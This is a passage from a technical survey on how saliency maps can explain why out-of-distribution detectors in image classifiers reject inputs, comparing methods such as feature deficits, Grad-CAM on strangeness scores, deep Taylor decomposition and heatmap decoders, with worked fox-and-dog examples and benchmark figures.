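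The third prediction was that training on additional classes would give the network more informative features and so improve detection. The test compared two networks on CIFAR-100, one trained on ten known classes and the other on those ten plus 80 more, with the remaining ten classes serving as unknowns. The score for both was the largest of the ten known-class logits, and the extra classes raised its AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The extra classes might also have given the network features that respond to the unknown objects, but unknown images still activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.588. This result is better evidence for the hypothesis than the blurring result, because the extra training mostly helped the score that relies on known-class features.

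*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* reports another result that favours the hypothesis. Its detector for CIFAR-10 classes performed better when the unknown images were cropped than when they were resized. The paper's explanation is that cropping breaks up an object's overall shape and so removes familiar features. However, cropping also makes an image look odder, so this result does not show whether the detector responded to missing features or to new ones.

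Dietterich and Guyer also expect the detector to accept images that show a familiar object beside an unknown one, though they did not test this. In a photograph of a known animal, such as a dog, beside an unknown one, such as a fox, the dog would activate the familiar features and produce a high max logit, so the detector would accept the image. A map of the score would highlight the dog without indicating that the image contains an unknown animal. They suggest finding the objects first and then scoring each one separately.

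### Why absence needs a reference

Gradient times input, applied to the features, gives feature $j$ a credit of $w_{jt} f_j$, where $t$ is the top class. If the feature is inactive, $f_j$ is zero, so the credit is zero however large the weight. Tracing the feature back to the pixels does not help, because an inactive ReLU unit has a gradient of zero. A missing feature therefore looks the same on the map as an irrelevant one. It also has no location, since nothing in the image corresponds to it.

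The deficit avoids the first problem. For an inactive feature it equals $w_{jt}\bar f_j$, where $\bar f_j$ is the feature's average activation on class $t$, so it is large whenever the class normally relies on that feature. But the deficit is defined only by comparison with that average.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, make the same point about saliency methods in general, which by construction highlight only what the input contains. They trained a small network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. For the output "no green pixel", integrated gradients highlighted the pixels of other colours and did not show that green mattered. The role of green became visible only when they mapped the same output on a second image that did contain a green pixel, which received a negative value.

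Something similar would work for the fox. A map of the dog logit on a photograph of a dog would highlight the dog's tail. Placing that map beside the fox's would show the user a feature that the network normally relies on but did not detect in the fox.

We can also calculate the fox's deficits directly. Its ears, snout, tail and background contributed 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 to the dog logit. Suppose accepted dogs average 2.5 each for the ears, snout and tail and 0.5 for the background, for a logit of 8. The fox's deficits are then 1.5 for the ears, 0.5 for the snout, 2.0 for the tail and 0 for the background. The tail has the largest deficit even though it was nearly dark on the max-logit map, where the snout was brightest. With a threshold of 6, giving the fox a typical dog's tail would raise its score to 6, just enough for acceptance. Giving it a typical dog's ears instead would raise the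 score only to 5.5.

These numbers depend on the reference, as a few invented alternatives show.

| Reference | Its contributions (ears, snout, tail, background) | The fox's deficits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted dog | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 2.0, 0 | 4 |
| Dogs that only just pass | 2.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.0, 0, 1.0, 0 | 2 |
| One dog lying on its tail | 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 4 |
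| Blank image | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.0, −2.0, −0.5, −0.5 | −4 |

The average dog is a suitable reference for a user who wants to know how the fox differs from a typical dog. To explain why the detector rejected the fox, dogs that barely pass are better, because the deficits then add up to the actual shortfall of 2. Using a single dog is risky, because if its tail is hidden, the explanation will omit the tail. If the reference is a blank image, the deficits are just the ordinary map with its signs reversed.

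The deficits also depend on which class is chosen. The fox's contributions to the cat logit were 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If accepted cats average 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the deficits are 1.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and the largest is now for the snout. For a max-logit detector, the top class is the obvious choice, but when two logits are nearly tied, as they were for the blurred cat or dog, showing the deficits for both classes is safer.

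An average also doesn't show how much the known images vary. A deficit of 2.0 at the tail means little if the tail's contribution often varies by that much among accepted dogs. Dietterich and Guyer plot one standard deviation on either side of each average, and an explanation for a user could include this range too.

The fox example also works only if someone can match the fox's tail to the tails in other photographs. Dietterich and Guyer's deficits are deficits in features, not regions. Averaging saliency maps pixel by pixel over dogs in different poses would blur the tails into the background, so the average would not be a usable reference.

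### Evidence from features that are present

A logit can also be low because of something in the image. Hesse and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classifiers by pasting small patches into a corner of the images that activated a unit most strongly. In a ResNet-50, the average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches, but to 0.03 with the patches that activated the unit least. Units that mattered for one dog breed often responded to that breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. Similarly, catlike ears on a fox might lower its dog logit. The ears are visible, so a map can mark them if it keeps negative values.

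In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors should also use features that the classifier suppresses. For any one class, most of the weights in the final layer are small because, when computing the dog logit, for example, the network often has to ignore features that help it recognise cats. An unknown object may activate these features in a way that dogs never do, but the small weights keep most of that activation out of the dog logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis. On their account, max logit fits the familiarity hypothesis because it discards the evidence from suppressed features.

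The COSTARR score uses the features before and after the weights are applied. It joins them into one long vector, measures the angle between this vector and the average for the predicted class, and multiplies the resulting similarity by a rescaled max logit. For one ImageNet class, a sample of known images had an average logit of 8.96 and the most confident unknown images averaged 8.14, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. Their average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. On NINCO, a collection of unknown images checked for overlap with ImageNet, max logit had an AUROC of 0.729 with ResNet-50 and 0.786 with Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. COSTARR raised these to 0.816 and 0.907.

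It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the suppressed features. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested similarity scores based on only one of the two sets, using a measure that rewards both correct labels and correct rejections. On ResNet-50 with NINCO, scores from the unweighted features reached 0.681, and those from the weighted features only 0.365. But each version also chose the label, so some of that gap may come from wrong labels rather than missed unknowns. On Hiera-H the two versions were almost equal, at 0.809 and 0.807, while max logit reached 0.706.

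The Hiera-H result suggests that the comparison with a class average matters more there than the suppressed features. Max logit and the weighted version use the same weighted features, but max logit only adds them up, so a very strong snout can make up for a missing tail. Comparing the features with the average pattern for dogs can reveal both the unusually strong snout and the missing tail.

Unknown images do not always activate features weakly. *ReAct* (2021) found that they can produce abnormally high activations, and traced these to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the feature vectors of unknown images are not generally shorter than those of known images. *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm and Inter-Class Separation* (2022) explains the separation of known and unknown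 images by differences in sensitivity rather than by missing features. In its analysis, training makes the features less sensitive to small changes in known images and more sensitive to small changes in unknown ones. This account and the missing-feature account could both be true, since one concerns sensitivity and the other the level of activation.

### Max logit against Mahalanobis

The prediction that max logit would beat the Mahalanobis score has held up worst. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared both scores with a new method on ImageNet classifiers, using eight collections of unknown images. On a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.753 for max logit. On ResNet-50, max logit did better, averaging 0.872 to the Mahalanobis score's 0.740.

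Müller and Hein's results show that training can reverse the order within a single architecture, although this looks like a difference between transformers and convolutional networks. They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five collections of unknown images. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent for four of the networks (lower is better). The last column uses a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales every feature vector to length 1.

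| Network and training | Max logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 48.4 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, "augreg" recipe | 34.6 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, "miil" recipe | 38.8 | 47.1 | 30.4 |

Müller and Hein trace many of the failures to the lengths of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of every class are spread around their mean in the same way. In many networks the lengths vary far too much for this to hold, so images with short feature vectors are scored as close to a known class even if they belong to none. Scaling the vectors largely removes the problem. The scaled version had a lower average FPR95 than max logit on all 44 networks.

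Irrelevant features can also hurt the Mahalanobis score. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a given collection of unknown images, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unknown images to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. Even a classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown images could not fully separate the harder collections from known images. Some unknown images therefore have features so similar to those of known images that there is no clear deficit to report.

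This counts against Dietterich and Guyer's broader conclusion that the leading methods all work by detecting a lack of familiarity. It does not refute the claim about how max logit works, because that claim does not require max logit to be the best score. A Mahalanobis distance grows when a feature is unusually strong or unusually weak. An explanation of a Mahalanobis rejection should therefore show deviations in both directions, and "the familiar features were missing" may be the wrong summary.

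### Looking for novelty directly

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, built a detector that combines both kinds of evidence. In one of their examples, rockets are the only known class, and a detector based on familiarity accepts aeroplanes because the two have similar features. They add a second score that measures how much of the image the network's features leave unexplained. For this they use a B-cos network, whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single set of weights, one for each input value. Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the image that the network uses. With $W(x)$ for the weights, the novelty score is

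$$1 - \cos\big(W(x),\,x\big),$$

which is high when the weights match the image poorly. Both of their scores run opposite to the convention used here, so higher means less familiar. The combined detector missed up to 40% fewer unknown images on difficult benchmarks, and its average AUROC over eight benchmarks was 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method.

But an unexplained region is not necessarily a new object. The network may ignore a patch of sky because sky does not help with its task. To address this, Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a separate detector for anything that looks interesting in an image, whatever its class. If it finds a region that activates fewer learned features than expected, that region may contain an unknown object. For the fox, such a detector could mark the whole animal, including the tail, which is nearly dark in the max-logit map.

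## Producing a map of the rejection score

Most procedures for turning the chosen score and reference into a map trace the score back through the network that computed it. Others rerun the detector on pieces of the image or train a second network to generate the map.

### Grad-CAM on a strangeness score

*InFeR*, the navigation system described earlier, applies Grad-CAM to a strangeness score. Its network learned to steer from 30 hours of recordings in which people drove a robot successfully. Training also pushed it to encode each image as a bell-shaped distribution close to the standard one, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. If the encoding of image $x$ has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ in coordinate $j$, the score is

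$$U(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

It is zero for the standard distribution, and higher means less familiar.

Producing the map takes one image and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of $U$ at the last layer of the image encoder. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the direction of the score determines whether the map shows evidence for or against rejection. Suppose a detector of this kind rejects the fox, with the following invented values.

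| | Ears | Snout | Tail | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangeness score, before negative values are removed | −0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Map of the strangeness score | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Map of the same score with its sign reversed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For the same rejection by the same detector, the map of the strangeness score marks what made the fox look unusual, while the map of the reversed score marks what made it look familiar. A user who doesn't know which way the score runs could easily think a bright snout caused the rejection. Showing the signed values in two colours would prevent this mistake and also show how much familiar evidence the strange tail outweighed.

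*InFeR* tests its maps on recordings of failures: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path, or an obstacle that suddenly appears at close range. The researchers marked which third of each frame (left, centre or right) contained the cause. Maps from the best version of the system matched these labels better than those of any rival method. To isolate the effect of the mapping procedure, two kinds of map were made from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw images, using the same weights. Grad-CAM on the strangeness score did better than the redrawing error at each pixel, which was high wherever there was fine texture. Training on steering also helped. In a scene with a closed door, the navigation network's map marked the door, while the autoencoder's Grad-CAM map marked irrelevant texture on the floor.

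The robot also acts on the maps. It adds up the brightness in each third of the view, turns away from a bright left or right side, and otherwise backs up. A "blind" version detected failures the same way but chose its manoeuvre at random. When an obstacle suddenly appeared at close range, each version detected it in 18 of 20 trials. The robot then recovered in 17 of those 18 with the map and 11 without. In cluttered spots that it could escape with a short manoeuvre, it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the map and 11 of 20 without. Some of the remaining failures came from spurious bright areas that steered the robot back into the clutter. When the camera went black, the map made no difference because there was nothing to turn away from, and both versions correctly asked for help.

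This is unusually practical evidence for a saliency map, although there were few trials and the robot used the map only for a coarse direction. A bright left side was a fairly good sign that the problem was on the left. The trials don't show that the individual bright patches were accurate.

An appendix replaces Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, which gives each location its own weight so that averaging does not dilute the signal from a small strange object. The new maps matched the labels better, especially for the weaker of the two navigation networks. But Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients when it computes the weights, so its maps leave out even more of the evidence that an image looked familiar.

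The map does not show the threshold either, and here the threshold changes during a run. The system sets it for each time step as the average score of familiar recordings plus a margin, so the same score can pass at one moment and fail at another.

### From distances to pixels

An older method started from detectors that learn from a single class. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, explained the one-class support vector machine, which keeps a set of training examples $u_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ and compares each new image with them:

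$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, k(x, u_j).$$

The similarity $k$ is largest when $x$ and $u_j$ are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart.

An image is an inlier, meaning it fits the class, if it resembles any one of the stored examples, so the test for an inlier is a maximum over similarities. It is an outlier only if even the nearest example is far away, which makes the outlier test a minimum over distances. Defining outliers by a maximum too would require far too many templates, because they would have to cover everything that isn't, say, an aeroplane. In practice the model uses soft versions of the maximum and minimum, in which the nearest examples count most.

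The distinction affects what an explanation should contain. When an image coincides with a stored example, the similarity falls off equally in every direction, so no pixel deserves more credit than another. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explain an inlier by listing the stored examples it resembles. Far from the data, two stored examples look almost equally distant, and what matters is how the image's pixels differ from theirs. They use $o(x) = -\log g(x)$ as the target for outliers because $g$ flattens out near zero for distant images while its negative logarithm keeps growing. A higher $o(x)$ means a less familiar image, as with the robot's score.

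The method, deep Taylor decomposition, is a form of relevance propagation. It first divides the outlier score among the stored examples, giving most of it to the nearest. It then passes each share on to the pixels, using integrated gradients with a reference on the line from the image towards that stored example. Kauffmann, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Detection and Explanation of Latent-class Contextual Anomalies*, put the result for a bell-shaped similarity into a single line:

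$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\cdot \frac{\alpha_j k(x,u_j)}{\sum_{l}\alpha_{l} k(x,u_{l})}\cdot \min\big(o(x),\, d_j\big),$$

where $d_j$ is the squared distance to $u_j$, scaled by the width of the similarity function. A pixel is relevant if it differs from a stored example more than other pixels do, if that example is among the nearest, and if the image really is an outlier. Suppose one stored example dominates, the image differs from it by 3, 1 and 0 at three pixels, and the outlier score is 5. The squared differences are 9, 1 and 0, so the pixels receive 4.5, 0.5 and 0.

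Because the new image is compared with stored examples, this map can mark something that is missing. If every stored image has a dark stroke where the new one is blank, the map highlights the blank pixels because they differ from their counterparts. Absent words were also marked when Kauffmann and colleagues trained the model on polite online comments and explained its scores for abusive ones. Common words such as "the" and "to" received relevance because they were missing.

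One experiment checked the maps against a known answer using images with two panels. The training images had a particular handwritten digit, such as a zero, on the left and nothing on the right. If a test image had the correct digit on the left and another digit on the right, the relevance should fall on the right. If the left digit was also wrong, the relevance should fall on both sides. Deep Taylor decomposition did this in both cases. A simple Gaussian model, which measures each pixel's distance from its mean relative to its usual variation, largely ignored the wrong digit on the left.

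Kauffmann and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is for a detector that should respond to both digits. But the right panel was blank in every training image, so any mark there is extremely unusual under a Gaussian model. The model's map may accurately show that its score depends mostly on the right panel. The Mahalanobis score discounts variation in a similar way, and its map should reflect that discount even if a person would weigh the two digits equally.

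In another test, on small photographs, removing differences from the stored examples lowered the outlier score fastest when deep Taylor decomposition set the order. The alternatives included the plain gradient, the difference from the single nearest example, and an edge detector.

A bright pixel means that the image differs there from the examples it most resembles, but the difference may not be a meaningful anomaly. In a photograph of a surface with a small defect, the map marked the defect but also some lamps. In one abusive comment, the most relevant word was "fantastic", which the writer had used sarcastically. The model does not detect sarcasm, and the word scored highly because polite comments seldom contain it. The differences are between raw pixels or small patches of them, so a familiar dog in an unfamiliar position could be bright almost everywhere.

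### A confident image as the reference

A classifier can also reject an image because its predictions are too uncertain. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, mapped the entropy of the class probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. Again, a high value counts towards rejection.

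Ordinary integrated gradients can use this target with a black image as the reference, but the result is hard to interpret. The blurred cat or dog has an entropy of about 0.70. If the classifier assigned a probability of one third to each class for a black image, that image's entropy would be 1.10. The map's values would then add up to −0.40, so the map would explain why the classifier is less uncertain about the photograph than about a black image.

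Perez and colleagues instead look for an image that resembles the original, gets the same predicted label, and leaves almost no doubt about it. They use a variational autoencoder, which turns an image into a short code and turns codes back into images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Encode the image, then adjust the code until the decoded picture gets the same label with near certainty while staying as close to the original as possible. This picture is the reference, $x^0$.
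2. Find a second code whose decoded picture reproduces the original as well as the autoencoder can.
3. Move in a straight line between the two codes, decoding a picture at each step. The path now runs through plausible images instead of through faded copies of one photograph.
4. Add a short straight path in pixel space from the reproduction to the original, to correct for what the autoencoder got wrong.
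5. Add up the effect of each pixel on the entropy along the whole path.

If $\gamma(a)$ is the image at position $a$ on this path, from $\gamma(0)=x^0$ to $\gamma(1)=x$, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\gamma(a))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(a)}{da}\,da, \qquad \sum_i R_i = H(x)-H(x^0) \approx H(x).$$

The equation for the sum is called the completeness property. It means that the pixels' attributions add up to the difference in entropy between the original image and the reference. Because the reference has almost no entropy, this sum is nearly all of the original's entropy. For the blurred animal, it would be about 0.70.

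The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and photographs of faces labelled for smiles, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. They blurred the pixels that contributed most to the uncertainty and measured how far the entropy fell. The table shows the average reduction after blurring 5% of the image's information, as estimated from compressed file size.

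| Procedure | Digits | Smiles | Bags under the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, plain reference | 51% | 8% | 12% |
| Integrated gradients, confident reference | 87% | 18% | 15% |
| Confident reference and path through generated images | 87% | 32% | 17% |

The better reference accounted for the whole gain on digits, but on smiles the path mattered about as much as the reference. These figures are favourable because Perez and colleagues tuned the blur strength for each task, and stronger blurring worsened the results for every method.

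A bright region on this map increased the classifier's uncertainty between known classes. In an example with ordinary integrated gradients, a cat-or-dog classifier was uncertain about a photograph, and the map marked a leash and a human hand. Such a map explains a rejection for ambiguity well, but it is much less suited to a rejection for novelty. The fox with logits of 1, 4 and −1 had an entropy of only about 0.23, because the classifier gave dog a high probability. If a max-logit detector rejects that fox, an entropy map has little entropy to distribute across the image, and it explains a quantity that the detector did not use.

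The path integral does not require entropy, however. With the max logit as the target and an accepted image as the reference, the contributions would add up to the difference between the two images' scores, much like the deficits calculated earlier for the fox. But an autoencoder trained only on cats, dogs and horses may not be able to reproduce a fox. Its output would then be some sort of dog, and most of the difference would fall on the last stretch of the path, which is a plain blend of pixels.

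### Comparing relevance with a class pattern

NERO, the detector for images of the digestive tract, works out each feature's relevance by passing the network's predictions back one layer. For feature $j$ with activation $f_j$ and weight $w_{jc}$ for class $c$,

$$r_j = \sum_c \frac{f_j w_{jc}}{b_c+\sum_k f_k w_{kc}}\,\hat y_c,$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the prediction for class $c$ and $b_c$ is its constant term. The constant terms receive a relevance of their own, $r_\beta$. After reducing the relevance values to their main directions of variation, NERO measures the distance to the average pattern $\mu_c$ of each known class:

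$$U(x) = \Big(\min_c \lVert r(x)-\mu_c\rVert + \lambda\,|r_\beta(x)|\Big)\sum_{j\in B}|\hat f_j|.$$

Here $\lambda$ puts the distance and the constant terms on the same scale, $B$ is the set of least relevant features, and $\hat f_j$ are their normalised activations. A higher score means the image is less familiar.

Anyone reusing the formula should check what $\hat y_c$ stands for. If it were the raw logit, it would equal the denominator and cancel. The relevance of the constant terms would then be the same for every image and could not help distinguish known images from unknown ones. Chhetri and colleagues report that this relevance helps a good deal, which suggests that they used something else, such as a probability.

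The tests of NERO used two collections of endoscopy images. Kvasir-v2 has 8,000 images in eight classes. Three healthy landmarks served as the known classes and the other five as unknown. GastroVision has 27 classes, 11 of them known, and some classes contain only a few images. The table compares NERO with whichever of ten other scores did best on each measure, for a small convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (DeiT).

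| Images and network | AUROC, NERO | AUROC, best other | FPR95, NERO | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | 0.908 | 0.918 | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 0.927 | 0.945 | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| GastroVision, ResNet-18 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| GastroVision, DeiT | 0.820 | 0.770 | 76.7% | 78.4% |

NERO is competitive, and on Kvasir-v2 it accepts fewer unknown images than any other score. On GastroVision, all the scores accept most of the unknown images when they accept 95% of the known ones. So an explanation of a GastroVision rejection would come from a detector that misses about three in four unknown images.

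There is much less evidence for the maps. Chhetri and colleagues show two cases. One compares the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach), which is a known class, with a polyp. The other compares the Z-line, where the oesophagus meets the stomach, with ulcerative colitis. The maps trace the four most relevant features of the known class. As described earlier, they are focused on accepted images and diffuse on rejected ones.

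A diffuse map shows that the features that normally carry the evidence for the pylorus provided no concentrated evidence for it in the image of the polyp, as Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis would predict. But the map only reflects the missing pylorus. It does not show where the polyp is, so a clinician would have no reason to expect a polyp where the map is brightest.

The selection of features is also a problem, because features chosen for responding strongly to the pylorus will tend to respond more weakly to almost anything else. An accepted image of the Z-line might produce equally diffuse maps for the four pylorus features. The two published cases compare a known class only with an unknown one, so they can't show that diffuse maps indicate an unknown class. Graphs of the average relevance of every feature have the same limitation, because they rank the features by their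 strength in the known class.

A more informative display would start with the features whose relevance differs most from the nearest class pattern, in either direction, because those features account for the distance in the score. Tracing them back to the image could mark the polyp if some feature had responded to it unusually strongly. If all the large differences were missing responses, the display could only list the features, without marking a location.

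### Scoring pieces of the image

A user who can run the detector but not see inside it can score parts of the image separately. *Not All Layers Are Equal* does this for Voyager, a detector built on CLIP. At each layer of CLIP, Voyager measures how confidently the image matches the name of one known class. A small additional network then selects which layers to average for each image.

To make a map, the procedure cuts out overlapping squares of 224 by 224 pixels, moving 24 pixels at a time, and scores each square as if it were a complete image. It subtracts the threshold $\tau$ from each score and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1:

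$$\tilde s = \frac{s-\tau}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. Each point on the map shows the average over the squares that cover it, after some smoothing. Red means that the squares scored above the threshold, and blue that they scored below it. Unlike a gradient map, this one uses the threshold, so its colours have a direct meaning: the detector would accept or reject these squares if they arrived as separate images.

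That differs from what each region contributed to the score of the whole photograph. In the earlier example, the average accepted dog's ears, snout and tail contributed 2.5 each and the background contributed 0.5, for a score of 8, above the threshold of 6. Suppose a crop keeps the contributions of the parts it shows. A crop with only the ears and snout scores 5, and one with only the tail scores 2.5. The detector would reject both, and the map would be blue there, although all three parts raised the dog's score. A fragment of a familiar object can easily fall below the threshold because the threshold comes from whole images.

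With a real network, a crop's score can also differ from its contribution because cropping removes the context and enlarges or cuts off the object. In Voyager, the additional network may also select different layers for a crop than for the full image, so two neighbouring squares may not get the same kind of score.

The method is better suited to photographs with several objects. If a fox stands beside a dog, the whole image may be accepted because of the dog, while the squares around the fox fall below the threshold. This is close to Dietterich and Guyer's suggestion of scoring objects separately. The fox's outline will be rough, though, because away from the edges of a large image, the score at each point is an average over 81 to 100 squares, many of which also contain the dog.

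*Not All Layers Are Equal* presents the maps as examples and does not measure their accuracy. The main examples are images that Voyager rejects and two other detectors accept. The other detectors' maps stay red over plants and textures that resemble known classes. Voyager is a strong detector, with an average FPR95 of 18.9% on four collections of unknown images, compared with 30.7% for a method that combines the same layers in a fixed way. Those figures measure its decisions and do not show whether the blue areas in its maps are the right ones. The maps also appear to use a simpler version of the score that omits the main detector's term for local patches.

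Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, had compared several region-based methods two years earlier. Their target was a competency score, an estimate of the probability that the classifier's label is correct:

$$C(x) = p_{\text{label}}(x)\; p_{\text{familiar}}(x).$$

The factor $p_{\text{label}}$ estimates how likely the label is to be right if the image resembles the training data, and $p_{\text{familiar}}$ uses Mahalanobis distances to estimate whether the image resembles that data. Higher values indicate greater competence.

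Four of their methods compute this score or its gradient. Cropping scores each cell of a grid separately, and masking hides everything except one segment. Both have the same weakness as Voyager's squares. Perturbation alters only one segment, so a rise in competency shows how much that segment was lowering it in its actual surroundings. This is closer to measuring the segment's contribution, although the alteration itself may make the image look unfamiliar. The gradient method averages the derivative of the score over each segment and needs no altered images.

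A low competency score can have two quite different causes, and a single map mixes them. The blurred cat or dog might have a label probability of 0.50 and a familiarity of 0.96, and the fox the reverse. Both would score 0.48. Taking the logarithm separates the causes:

$$\nabla \log C = \nabla \log p_{\text{label}} + \nabla \log p_{\text{familiar}}.$$

Pohland and Tomlin map only the combined score. Showing its two terms as separate maps, along with the two probabilities, would let the user see whether a region made the label doubtful or made the image look unlike the training data.

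### Training a second network to draw the map

The fifth method that Pohland and Tomlin tested hides one segment at a time and has an autoencoder fill in the gap from the classifier's features. If the result differs a lot from the original, the method treats the segment as unfamiliar. It does not use the competency score. This method and the gradients did best when something unfamiliar had lowered the competency, and both were fast.

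The researchers judged accuracy against regions that people had marked as absent from the training data. By that standard, the autoencoder is useful for finding strange objects. It is weaker as an explanation of the score, because a segment, perhaps one of fine gravel, can be hard to redraw without having affected the score. A plain dark patch may be easy to redraw even if it badly misled the classifier.

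Hornauer and Belagiannis, in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, went further and let the second network make the decision. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a decoder that receives its features and predicted label and draws a map the size of the image. For a known image, the decoder had to produce zeros everywhere. For a sample outlier $x_o$, they looked among the known training images with the same predicted label for the one with the most similar features, $x_{i^*}$. The decoder then had to reproduce the difference between the two, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

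$$h_o = x_{i^*} - x_o.$$

The detection score is the average strength of the finished map, taking the strongest colour channel at each of its $N$ pixels:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\text{colour}} |\hat h_i(x)|.$$

The detector rejects an image if the score exceeds a threshold. Each pixel contributes exactly its brightness divided by $N$ to the score, without the approximations in the gradient methods.

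The decoder worked well as a detector. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an average AUROC of 0.965 and an FPR95 of 15.4%, while the best figures among five other scores were 0.923 and 36.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with more classes, its AUROC was about the same as the best alternative's (0.853 against 0.855), and its FPR95 was lower (54.7% against 61.1%). The comparison is somewhat uneven because the decoder had trained on thousands of sample outliers, including 10,000 for CIFAR-10. With fewer outliers, its performance dropped, considerably for one of the two networks tested.

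Although the map divides the score exactly, it does not show what the classifier relied on or why the decoder drew a particular area brightly. The map accounts for the decoder's decision, but the decoder works from a summary of the image and has learned what to draw. Explaining the brightness would take another saliency map, with the decoder's score as its target.

The training targets also make the brightness hard to interpret. Suppose a photograph shows a known dog in snow, and the most similar training image shows a dog on grass. The images differ at almost every pixel, yet the decoder should draw nothing, because the dog is known. If a fox replaces the dog, the decoder should draw all the differences, including the snow. A bright patch of snow would then mean that the decoder treated the image as an outlier and predicted that its background differs from that of the nearest known image,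 not that the snow caused the rejection.

The published maps fit this reading. In the landscape and texture examples, the decoder marked regions across the entire image. The result was more selective for a known image, a photograph of a horse. As Hornauer and Belagiannis brightened the photograph, more of the map lit up, but even at the highest setting the head stayed dark in the map while most other pixels were bright. They take this to show that the head remained recognisable, which is plausible, but they did not test whether the classifier was still using it.

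### How the procedures compare

The table lists what each procedure actually maps. For the competency score, it includes only the two methods that did best.

| Method | Target | Access needed | Reference | Main risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a strangeness score (*InFeR*) | Distance of the encoding from a standard distribution | Gradients and feature maps | The standard distribution, built into the score | Taking dark regions for irrelevant ones when they made the image look familiar |
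| One-class deep Taylor decomposition (Kauffmann and colleagues) | Distance from all stored examples | Stored examples and their weights | The nearest stored examples | Taking a shifted object or a rare detail for a meaningful anomaly |
| Path from a confident image (Perez and colleagues) | Entropy of the class probabilities | Gradients and a generative model | A similar generated image with the same label and almost no doubt | Taking hesitation between known classes for novelty |
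| NERO's feature maps (Chhetri and colleagues) | Relevance of four features that are strong in a known class | Internal features and weights | Accepted images of that class, shown alongside | Taking a diffuse map for a sign of an unknown class |
| Sliding window (*Not All Layers Are Equal*) | Score of each crop | Only the ability to run the detector | A threshold set on whole known images | Taking a crop's score for its contribution to the whole image |
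| Competency gradients (Pohland and Tomlin) | Estimated probability that the label is correct | Gradients and a division of the image into segments | None | Confusing a doubtful label with an unfamiliar image |
| Reconstruction error (Pohland and Tomlin) | Error in redrawing a hidden segment | Classifier features and a trained autoencoder | The autoencoder's own guess | Taking detail that is hard to redraw for the cause of a low score |
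| Heatmap decoder (Hornauer and Belagiannis) | Average strength of the map itself | Classifier features, known images and sample outliers | The most similar known image with the same predicted label, used in training | Taking the decoder's drawing for the classifier's reasoning |

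## Testing whether the highlighted regions affect the rejection

A saliency map can look sensible and still have little to do with the detector's score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network, and found that some of the results were very similar. On a photograph of the fox, an edge detector would trace the ears, snout and tail, which a user could easily mistake for an explanation of the rejection.

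### Randomising the network

A good first test is to deliberately damage the network and see whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot explain what the network learned.

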